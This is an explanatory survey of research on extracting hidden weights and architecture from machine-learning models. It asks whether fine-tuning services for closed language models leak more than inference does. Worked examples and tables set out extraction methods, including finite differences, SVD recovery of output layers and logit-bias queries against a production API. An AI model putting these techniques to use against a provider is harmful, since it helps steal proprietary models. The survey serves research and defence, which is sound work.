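# What fine-tuning services reveal about the weights of closed AI models

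## Closed weights and what a fine-tuning service returns

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, on its own servers. Customers send text to the model through a service and get text back. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a customer's own examples. The customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired answers, the developer runs the training, and the customer can then use the resulting model through the service. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a finished job returns a model ID to use in later requests, a results file, and some figures on how the training went. OpenAI keeps both the original weights and the fine-tuned ones.

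A customer who fine-tunes a closed model may plausibly learn more about its weights than one who only prompts it, because training changes the weights and the service returns figures computed from them. The additional leak may also be small, because the figures are few and coarse, and ordinary prompting has already revealed more than developers expected. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire output layer of two OpenAI models for under $20, without any fine-tuning. Inference, the ordinary use of a model to generate text, is therefore the baseline for any claim about fine-tuning.

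The question is becoming partly historical. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and according to its *Deprecations* page, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

### From hidden state to loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The last part of this computation is simple enough to do by hand.

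For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might receive the text "The cat sat on the". Its layers turn the text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, say (2, 1). The length of this list, here two, is the hidden dimension. The output layer is a matrix with one row for each token. Multiplying a row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding the products gives that token's raw score, or logit.

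| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.705 | −0.349 |
| roof | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.259 | −1.349 |
| moon | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.035 | −3.349 |

The softmax function computes the probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Here the results are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and their sum is 28.5. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, and every entry in the last column equals the logit minus 3.349. Someone who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits exactly, apart from one constant that all of them share.

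A training example also includes the target token, which is the token that should come next. If the target is "roof", the loss is the negative of its log-probability, 1.349. If the target is "mat", the loss is 0.349, because the model already gives "mat" a higher probability. For an answer of many tokens, the service adds up or averages the losses of the individual tokens, and training lowers the result.

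Real models do the same on a larger scale. The LLaMA models, which Meta released openly, have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues. The narrowest model has 131 million weights in its output layer, which is only the last of many layers.

### What happens in a training step

The computation from text to loss is called the forward pass. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to produce the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. In the example with target "roof", the gradient for the "roof" row is about (−1.48, −0.74). The minus signs mean that raising either weight would lower the loss.

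An optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest kind multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the "roof" row moves from (0.5, 1) to about (0.65, 1.07), and the other two rows move in the opposite direction. If the hidden state stays the same, the loss on the same example falls from 1.349 to 0.880.

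At an ordinary learning rate, only the loss from the first step describes the base model, the model as it stood before the customer's fine-tuning, because each later loss comes from weights the job has already changed. If the learning rate is set to one millionth, the loss falls by only about five millionths. The service still treats the job as training and reports losses, but they all effectively describe the base model. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses such tiny learning rates to study Google's Gemini tuning service.

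Services usually train on a batch of examples at a time, averaging their losses and making one step for the whole batch. If a batch contains a "roof" example and a "mat" example, the reported loss is 0.849, but many other pairs of losses have the same average. An epoch is one pass through the whole training file. Customers can usually set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, or at least a multiplier on the learning rate.

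Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and so produces a file as large as the original model. Many services use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and learns a correction to it in the form of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Where the layer used to compute *W*₀*x* for an input *x*, it now computes

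*W*₀*x* + *BAx*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or 151 million entries each. At rank 4, *A* and *B* together have 98,304 entries. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at that rank, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *B* starts as all zeros, so the correction is also zero at first, and the first forward pass is exactly that of the base model.

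With LoRA, a provider could also share only part of the fine-tuned model, giving the customer the adapter, *A* and *B*, and keeping *W*₀. Full fine-tuning does not allow this, because the new weights are the old ones plus a modest change, so anyone who has them has something very close to the base model.

### Architecture, weights and behaviour

We can judge what a fine-tuning service reveals about a model's weights by what a customer could write down about them after using it. Counting any output that depends on the weights as a leak would be too loose to be useful, because every answer a model gives depends on them.

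An attacker might learn a fact about the architecture, such as the hidden dimension or the number of layers, which fixes the shape of the weight matrices but doesn't reveal any of their entries. An attacker might also learn the actual values of some weights, which is called parameter recovery. Recovery often leaves a known ambiguity. For example, doubling every entry of the output layer and halving the hidden state gives the same logits, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart from the outputs. An attacker who has recovered the output layer up to such a transformation has still learned nearly everything about it.

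In functional copying, the customer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitation need not resemble the original inside. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack by Birch and colleagues that copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour on particular tasks into RoBERTa-Large, an older model with only 355 million parameters. No weight in the small model corresponds to any weight in the large one. *JudgeStealer* also proposes its own attack, which copies how a model grades other models' answers. It uses only the model's replies, with no access to logits, and reached up to 87.0% accuracy at picking the better of two answers in tests on targets that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Functional copying can do a developer serious commercial harm, but only recovered parameters and facts about the architecture count as leakage about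 weights in the strict sense.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates the theft of exact properties from the theft of approximate behaviour. The exact properties include architecture, learned parameters and training hyperparameters, which are settings such as batch size that don't directly reveal a weight's value. Sun and colleagues make much the same distinction, but call the two categories component extraction and functionality extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats parameter and architecture recovery as one of three types of functionality extraction. A headline about "model extraction" can therefore refer to any of these, and readers need to check what the attacker obtained.

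Parameter recovery and copying also have different measures of success. Researchers usually measure parameter recovery by the gap between the recovered values and the true ones. For copying, Oliynyk and colleagues describe accuracy, which compares the copy's answers with the correct ones, and fidelity, which compares them with the target's answers, including its mistakes. A copy can score well on both without containing information about any of the target's weights, but recovering all the parameters also reproduces the target's behaviour exactly.

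### What comes back, from text to adapter

Services differ in how much of the computation they expose. The table lists the possible returns from least to most detailed, with the amount of each for a batch of eight examples with 50-token answers.

| Return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Generated text | Tokens, without scores |
| Aggregate loss | 1 number |
| Loss per example | 8 numbers |
| Log-probabilities of the target tokens | 400 numbers |
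| Gradients | 1 number per trained weight: 32,768 for a rank-4 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 16.8 million for the matrix itself |
| Trained adapter | The same 32,768 numbers of *A* and *B*, once per job or saved checkpoint |

Anyone with the 400 log-probabilities can compute the eight losses and then their average, but nobody can recover the losses from the average or the log-probabilities from the losses. The size of gradients and adapters, however, depends on how many weights the job trains, not on how much data the customer sends. The adapter comes last because it consists of parameters, although it combines the effects of many steps and may reveal less than the separate gradients of those steps would.

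OpenAI's service is near the top of the table. Its sample checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) includes a loss of 0.134 and a mean token accuracy of 0.874, both computed over the customer's whole validation file, a set of examples kept out of training. If the loss is the usual average per token, 0.134 corresponds to a typical probability of about 87% for the target tokens. The checkpoint is from step 2,000, so both figures describe a model that training has already changed. Labunets and colleagues report that Google's Gemini service, further down the table, returned the training loss for every step, in shuffled order. At a batch size of one, a step's loss is the loss of a single example.

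Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for developers, gives customers still more control. They write the training loop themselves, call the forward and backward pass and the optimizer step as separate functions, and can download the trained weights afterwards. Tinker offers only models whose weights are already public, so it has no secret base weights to leak, but a provider could offer the same interface for a closed model.

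### Comparing a return with inference

Whether any of these returns adds to what a prompting customer can learn depends on four things: availability, precision, number and cost.

Availability comes first because a value from fine-tuning adds nothing if inference also supplies it, however detailed it is. Labunets and colleagues note that Cohere and GooseAI return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at inference, that OpenAI returns the top 20, and that some providers return none. A fine-tuning loss on a single target token is redundant if inference returns the full list. It may not be if inference returns only the top 20, since the customer chooses the target in training and can choose a token that the model would hardly ever produce. OpenAI's inference service once also gave log-probabilities for the customer's own prompt, which provided nearly the same information as the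 loss, but Carlini and colleagues report that the company removed the option.

A customer who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. In the three-token example, "moon" appears about once in 28 tries, and estimating its probability to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 2,700 tries. For a token with a probability of one in a million, it takes 100 million. One loss value on a chosen target would replace all these tries, provided the service reports it with enough digits.

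How much a returned loss reveals depends on its precision. A loss printed to three decimal places can take about a thousand values between 0 and 1, which is roughly ten bits of information, and averaging over a batch loses more detail. For comparison, the methods that Carlini and colleagues tried on inference services recovered logits to between 6 and 23 bits of precision, depending on what the interface allowed.

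The number of values returned also matters, because an attacker who wants to solve for unknown weights generally needs at least as many equations as unknowns. Oliynyk and colleagues express this as queries per parameter. The earliest attack they cover, on simple linear classifiers, took at least 11 queries per weight, and a later method that sets up and solves equations took between one and four. Both worked on models that are tiny by present standards. A fine-tuning job with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts, run for ten epochs at a batch size of one, takes 100 steps and could return at most 100 training losses, far fewer than the 131 million entries in the LLaMA output layer mentioned above.

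Comparing fine-tuning with inference means counting time as well as money. An inference query usually takes seconds, while OpenAI warns that a training job may take several minutes or hours. Even if inference withholds a value that fine-tuning supplies, fine-tuning may not be worthwhile if an attacker can reconstruct the value from quick, inexpensive queries. For example, Carlini and colleagues could recover logits to 18 bits at 3.7 queries each without log-probabilities, as long as the service let them adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

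## 2016 to 2023: what gradients reveal about a hidden network

In 2016 several companies already sold something close to fine-tuning. Amazon and Google trained models on customers' data, kept the models on their own servers and charged for predictions. The weights came entirely from the customer's data, so there was no base model to protect. But charging for predictions only works if nobody can copy the model cheaply. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that many of these models were easy to copy, because the services returned precise probabilities along with each predicted class.

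Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, is the simplest case. It has a weight for each of its *d* inputs and a constant *β*, and it returns the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *β*))).

An attacker can undo this formula, because ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) equals *w*·*x* + *β*. Each prediction therefore gives one linear equation, and *d* + 1 predictions are enough to solve for every parameter. For example, a model with two inputs might return 0.269 for (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.119 for (0, 1). The logarithms are −1, 1 and −2, so *β* is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1.

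Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to recover models of this kind, and the probabilities from their copies matched the originals to within a billionth. They also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's real service, and copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

The same approach gives a less certain result on a neural network. Each returned probability is still an equation in the unknown parameters, but the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to solve them by training, which means adjusting a network of the same shape until its probabilities match the target's. Training can find parameters that differ from the true ones but fit almost as well. For a network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries and got a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. They also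 copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters using about 41,000 queries. That was too few to determine the parameters, but the copy's probabilities were off by only about a thousandth.

### Input gradients and hidden units

A gradient contains more numbers than a prediction, so it could give an attacker more information per query. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) considers services that explain their predictions, for example by showing which pixels of an image affected the answer most. The most basic such explanation is the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's output would change with each input value. (The gradient used in training gives these rates for the weights instead.) If the model is linear, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, the input gradient is *w*, so one query reveals the whole model.

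Milli and colleagues then analysed networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active when its sum is positive. Their idea works on a network small enough to follow by hand:

*f* = 2·relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − relu(*x*₁ − 3*x*₂).

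Suppose unit P computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and unit Q computes *x*₁ − 3*x*₂. If the attacker holds *x*₂ at 1 and raises *x*₁, P becomes active when *x*₁ passes −1, and Q when *x*₁ passes 3.

| *x*₁, with *x*₂ = 1 | Active units | Output | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | None | 0 | (0, 0) |
| −1 to 3 | P | 2*x*₁ + 2 | (2, 2) |
| Above 3 | P and Q | *x*₁ + 5 | (1, 5) |

The gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. Subtracting (2, 2) from (1, 5) gives (−1, 3). P is active on both sides of the boundary, so its contribution cancels out, leaving Q's incoming weights, (1, −3), multiplied by Q's outgoing weight, −1.

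The difference alone doesn't show how to split this product, but, as with the output layer, this kind of scaling doesn't change what the network computes. The sign does matter, because relu(*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) and relu(3*x*₂ − *x*₁) switch at the same boundary but are active on opposite sides of it. Milli and colleagues' algorithm determines the signs by also using the network's outputs. At (0, 1), the example network returns 2, but it would return −1 if Q were active on the other side.

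To find the boundaries, the attacker picks a line through the space of inputs and compares the gradients at its two ends and its midpoint. If the gradient changes between one end and the middle, the attacker keeps that half and repeats. Fourteen halvings narrow an interval of length 10 to less than a thousandth, and the attacker runs a separate search for each unit. Milli and colleagues proved that recovering a network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden units takes on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries, regardless of *d*. Their proof assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. With outputs alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of *d* times *h* queries, because the network has that many weights and each output is one number.

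In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a cruder method that works on any architecture. They trained a new network to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs, which produces a functional copy. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while ordinary queries took 1,000 to reach the same accuracy. The advantage shrank as the models became more complex. For a one-layer classifier, one gradient query replaced 784 ordinary ones, but for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks, it replaced only about ten. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was used to copy a VGG-11.

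MEGEX, a later attack, also uses supplied gradients to copy a model. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, reports a proof that a copier with these gradients can make the same training updates as someone who has the target's weights. The result is still a functional copy, meaning a model that behaves like the target.

### Estimating gradients from outputs

Milli and colleagues relied on a hypothetical explanation service to supply gradients. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates them from ordinary outputs. In the example above, the network returns 9 at (4, 1), 9.01 at (4.01, 1) and 9.05 at (4, 1.01). Dividing the two increases by 0.01 gives the exact gradient, (1, 5). This method, called finite differences, takes *d* + 1 outputs per gradient for an input with *d* values, or 785 for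 an MNIST image with 784 pixels. If the attacker can change the inputs by tiny amounts and the outputs are precise enough, the outputs reveal everything a supplied gradient would, but the attacker needs more queries.

Jagielski and colleagues also found the boundaries faster. The output follows a straight line between boundaries, so the attacker can find the line near each of two points and calculate where the two lines cross. In the example, the outputs near *x*₁ = 0 follow 2*x*₁ + 2 and those near *x*₁ = 5 follow *x*₁ + 5, so the lines cross at *x*₁ = 3, where both equal 8. If the network returns 8 there, the attacker has almost certainly found the only boundary between the two points. Otherwise, there are more boundaries, and the attacker searches a smaller interval.

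They tested the attack on networks with one hidden layer and between 12,500 and 100,000 parameters. At the largest size, the copy disagreed with the original on only 2 of 10,000 test images. Such close agreement could still hide a sizeable error in the parameters, because about one gradient estimate in 10,000 failed and left a wrong weight behind. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) measured this attack on a network of about the same size in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and found that the worst recovered weight was off by 0.29.

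Networks with more hidden layers are harder to extract. A boundary can come from a unit in any layer, and the attacker doesn't know which. Later units take their inputs from earlier ones, so the attacker can't set those inputs directly. Small errors in recovering the first layer also cause larger ones in the next. Carlini and colleagues dealt with these problems in 2020 by treating extraction as codebreaking, with the layers as the rounds of a cipher. They recovered the first layer very precisely, used it to work out which boundaries belonged to deeper layers, and then repeated the attack on the next layer.

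| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 1 | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% agreement |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% agreement |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | Largest weight error about 1.4 billionths |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | Largest weight error about 1.1 trillionths |

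The attacks in the last two rows recovered parameters in the strict sense, apart from the order of the units and the scaling described above. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could send any input, and received outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding noise or returning only the predicted label would easily break their attack.

Cryptographers have since worked on loosening these conditions. Some of their attacks use only predicted labels. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) deals with deeper networks, and *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a variant of ReLU that doesn't set negative numbers to zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cover attackers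 who don't know the architecture.

No such method can work efficiently on every network, though. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks behave distinctively only in a tiny part of the input space, where an attacker is unlikely to look. If each input can take 256 values, as a pixel can, extracting a suitably built network only 12 units wide can take on the order of 4 billion queries. Nobody trains networks to look like this, but the proof means that a successful attack always depends on some assumption about its target.

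### Why these attacks fail on language models

Today's language models are transformers, a much more complicated architecture. In a 2024 paper on production models, Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why the earlier attacks don't carry over.

One obstacle is that language models take tokens as inputs. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change the word "cat" by 0.01, so finite differences are no longer practical. A service that returned gradients for the vectors that represent tokens inside the model would get round this obstacle, but the others would remain.

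Transformers also lack the straight-line structure that the attacks rely on. Many use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so there is no sharp boundary where the gradient jumps. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues said ReLU was the one assumption their attack couldn't do without. Researchers have begun to drop that assumption, and Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on networks with other activation functions at the CRYPTO conference in 2026. But other parts of a transformer cause similar problems. Attention, which lets the model combine information from different tokens, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Normalization rescales each vector by a factor that depends on the vector itself. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes it harder to separate one layer from the next.

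Scale is another obstacle. The output layer of the smallest LLaMA model alone has about 1,300 times as many weights as the largest network in the table. The attack on that network took about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, the LLaMA layer would take about 4 billion queries.

Finally, language model services return numbers with limited precision. To stay on one side of a boundary, the attacker may need a step as small as 0.0001. In the example network, that step in *x*₁ raises the output from 9 to 9.0001. If the service rounds to three decimal places, it returns 9.000 both times and the slope appears to be zero. The 2024 attack avoided most of these difficulties by starting from the last layer instead of the first.

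### Gradient inversion recovers data

Researchers have had more success using gradients to recover training data from deep networks. Their work concerns federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends every user the current weights. Each user computes a gradient on their own data and sends it back, and the server combines the gradients to update the model. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that these gradients, which people had assumed were safe to share, can be used to reconstruct images pixel by pixel and text token by token.

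A single linear layer shows why this is possible. Suppose the layer computes *y* = *Wx*, and let *e* be the error vector, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of *y*. The gradient for the weights is then

∂*L*/∂*W* = *e* *x*ᵀ,

which is a matrix in which every row is the input *x* multiplied by one entry of *e*. In the earlier example with "mat", "roof" and "moon", the hidden state going into the output layer was (2, 1) and the target was "roof". The errors are the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted for the target, or about 0.705, −0.741 and 0.035. The gradient's rows are therefore about (1.41, 0.71), (−1.48, −0.74) and (0.07, 0.04). Apart from rounding, each row has entries in the ratio two to one, so anyone who sees the gradient learns the layer's input up to scale. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the gradient for those constants is *e* itself,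 and dividing by it gives the input exactly.

For a batch, the gradient is an average of several such matrices, which mixes the inputs together. In deeper networks, attackers usually start with random data, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the data until this gradient matches the one the user sent. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) compared gradients in a more robust way and reconstructed high-resolution images from trained deep networks. Averaging the gradients over several images or several training steps didn't reliably protect the users. The field is still active, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) cites attacks on transformers and attacks that recover whole batches exactly.

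In federated learning, the attacker already knows the weights and wants the data, so these results don't show that a fine-tuning service would expose its model if it returned gradients. A fine-tuning customer supplied the data and wants the weights. The trial-and-error method can't recover them because it requires them from the start. The attacker has to run the model to find out which gradient the guessed data would produce.

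The formula for the linear layer shows the same thing. The weight gradient, *e* *x*ᵀ, contains the layer's input directly but depends on *W* only through the errors. The input gradient, *W*ᵀ*e*, contains the weights, and Milli and colleagues used this kind of gradient. Training services work with weight gradients, so neither line of research directly answers the fine-tuning question. For a layer deep inside a closed model, the customer also doesn't know the input *x*, because it depends on the hidden weights of earlier layers. This is one reason adapter gradients need separate treatment.

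### Split federated learning

The closest precedent for a fine-tuning customer's position is split federated learning, which hides part of the model from its clients. Each client holds the first layers of a network, and a server keeps the rest. The client runs its own data through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, along with the correct labels. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client needs to train its own layers.

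Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, asked whether a malicious client could use this to copy the server's layers. Much like a fine-tuning customer, their attacker knows the data and receives gradients but can't see the server's weights. It also has some advantages: it knows the first layers completely, knows the architecture of the others, and receives input gradients for the server's part of the network. The server returns no predictions, so the attacker can't use outputs to settle signs as Milli and colleagues did.

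Li and colleagues tried five attacks, all of which train a substitute for the server's layers:

- Craft-ME starts with random inputs and uses the returned gradients to adjust them until the server's loss is small for a chosen label. It then trains the substitute on these inputs and labels.
- GAN-ME uses the gradients to train a generator, a second network that produces many such inputs.
- GM-ME takes images from a similar data set and trains the substitute to produce the same gradients as the server.
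- Train-ME trains the substitute on a small part of the real training data, together with the known first layers. It uses no gradients.
- SoftTrain-ME adds information from gradients to Train-ME. It asks for the gradient under every possible label and uses the similarities between them to estimate how plausible each wrong label is.

The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 91.89%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Li and colleagues allowed 100,000 gradient queries and gave the last two attacks 1,000 training images. The table shows the accuracy of the copies when the server's weights were fixed or nearly so, as in fine-tuning with a very small learning rate.

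| Attack | 2 layers on the server | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| GAN-ME | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| GM-ME | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| Train-ME | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

With two layers on the server, every attack matched the original's accuracy. With eight, the three attacks that had gradients but no training data did badly, and GM-ME was barely better than guessing. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the network. On MobileNetV2, another image network, GM-ME still reached 91.9% with five blocks of layers on the server, against 93.8% for the original.

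Gradients contributed little to the strong results at the bottom of the table. Train-ME, which uses no gradients, did best with two and five layers on the server, and with eight layers the gradients in SoftTrain-ME added only one percentage point. When Li and colleagues trained a whole network on the same 1,000 images without the known first layers, it reached only 49.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from having those layers. Gradients helped more on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. With five layers on the server, SoftTrain-ME reached 74.5% and Train-ME 67.7%.

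Gradient attacks also did worse when the server's weights kept changing. When the clients trained the network from scratch, GM-ME's accuracy with two layers on the server fell from 92.0% to 53.1%, because gradients from different steps came from different versions of the model. A fine-tuning customer who can set a tiny learning rate would avoid this problem.

All five attacks produce functional copies. Li and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy and fidelity but didn't compare their weights with the original's. In a test with five layers on the server and 10,000 gradient queries, they also gave the substitute a different shape from the server's layers. A Craft-ME copy twice as wide as the original reached 79.0%, while a copy with the same shape reached 76.7%. The wider copy can't have recovered the original weights one by one, because it has far more of them.

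A closed language model would be a harder target because its provider keeps every layer, including the first ones, which helped Li and colleagues so much. But its customers can usually query it for outputs, which the server in these experiments didn't allow. When Li and colleagues tested a server that did, existing attacks that use only predictions made very accurate copies even if the server held most of the layers, given enough queries and images from a similar data set. Ordinary inference was therefore more useful than gradients for copying the VGG-11 network when most of the model was hidden.

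## 2024: recovering the output layer from log-probabilities

In early 2024, two groups published nearly the same attack on the output layer of language models. Carlini and colleagues used theirs for the under-$20 recovery mentioned at the start. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described theirs in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both attacks work because the output layer turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one.

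### Why logits leak

We can see why by adding "rug" and "sea" to the vocabulary of the three-token model from the first section. The model now has five tokens, but its hidden dimension is still two. The table gives its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of the output layer | Prompt 1, hidden state (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden state (0, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
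| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| roof | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| moon | (1, −2) | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| rug | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| sea | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a customer can see the logits but not the rows or the hidden states. The logits for prompt 3 are those for prompt 1 plus twice those for prompt 2. The logits for a fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two sets, because any hidden state with two entries is a combination of (2, 1) and (0, 1). Each prompt returns five logits, but these sets of logits never span more than two dimensions. By counting those dimensions, the customer learns the hidden dimension.

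The answers also contain information about the weights. If the customer reads the logits for prompts 1 and 2 across instead of down, "mat" gets the row (3, 1), "roof" gets (2, 1), "moon" gets (0, −2), and so on. With the hidden state (1, 2), these rows give exactly the logits of prompt 3. They are the true output layer *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G*, whose columns are the first two hidden states:

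*Ŵ* = *WG*.

The customer doesn't know *G*, so the true rows remain unknown. But the recovered rows have the same linear relations as the true ones. In both versions, "mat" minus "roof" equals half of "rug". The lengths of the rows and the angles between them aren't preserved.

In general, *G* has as many rows and columns as the hidden dimension. For the narrowest LLaMA model, an attacker with enough logits could determine the output layer's 131 million weights up to the 16.8 million unknown entries of *G*.

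Real services round their numbers, so no answer is an exact combination of the others. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors spreads out. Each direction has a singular value, which measures the spread along it. For the three columns of logits above, the singular values are 8.87, 2.90 and 0. If every logit were off by about a thousandth, the last value would be roughly that size instead of zero, and the large drop after the second value would still give the hidden dimension. The same calculation produces an estimate of *WG*.

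The attacker needs more answers than the model has hidden dimensions. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found no drop in the singular values with fewer than 2,048 answers. With more, the number of large singular values stayed at 2,048. If a service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, every value in an answer is shifted by the same unknown constant, which the attacker removes by subtracting the answer's average from each value.

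### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models with public weights, reading the logits directly.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
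| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences per weight. A randomly initialized matrix had an error of about 0.02, which is 33 times the error for GPT-2 XL and about 670 times the error for Pythia-1.4B. The researchers calculated the errors by using the true weights to find the *G* that fits best. An attacker doesn't have the true weights, so the figures measure how accurately the method recovers *WG*, not *W* itself.

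GPT-2 Small is the only clear miss, because at the model's default precision its hidden states spread in only 757 directions. At higher precision all 768 appear, but the last dozen or so have very small singular values. The method measures how many dimensions a model uses in practice, which can be slightly fewer than it was designed to have.

### Logit bias as a way to see every token

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 for its newer models. But it also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of up to 300 tokens by up to 100 each before the softmax. Customers use it to ban words or keep answers within a fixed format.

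A customer could use logit bias to push unlikely tokens into the top five and read their log-probabilities. The bias also changes the constant that the softmax subtracts, but all tokens in the same answer share that constant, so it cancels when the customer compares two of them. For example, if "moon" has a logit of 0 for prompt 1 and "mat" has 3, a bias of 10 on "moon" puts its log-probability 7 above that of "mat". Subtracting the 10 shows that "moon" is 3 below "mat" without the bias. Each query can measure four new tokens, because the fifth place holds the token that is most likely without the bias, which serves as the reference.

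Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for services that return less.

| What the attacker can use | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, four new tokens at a time | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five log-probabilities, five new tokens at a time | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Generated token only, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
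| Generated token only, many tokens at a time | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Generated token only, many tokens with better-chosen biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The second method does not use the comparison token and should need only 0.2 queries per logit. In practice, it magnifies rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat queries and still gets less precise results.

The third method infers an unlikely token's probability without making that token appear among the returned log-probabilities. It lowers the token's logit by 1 and measures how much the probability of the most likely token rises. In the original three-token example, lowering the logit of "moon" by 1 raises the probability of "mat" from 0.705 to 0.721, and the size of the rise gives the probability of "moon". The rise is tiny for a very unlikely token, which explains the method's low precision.

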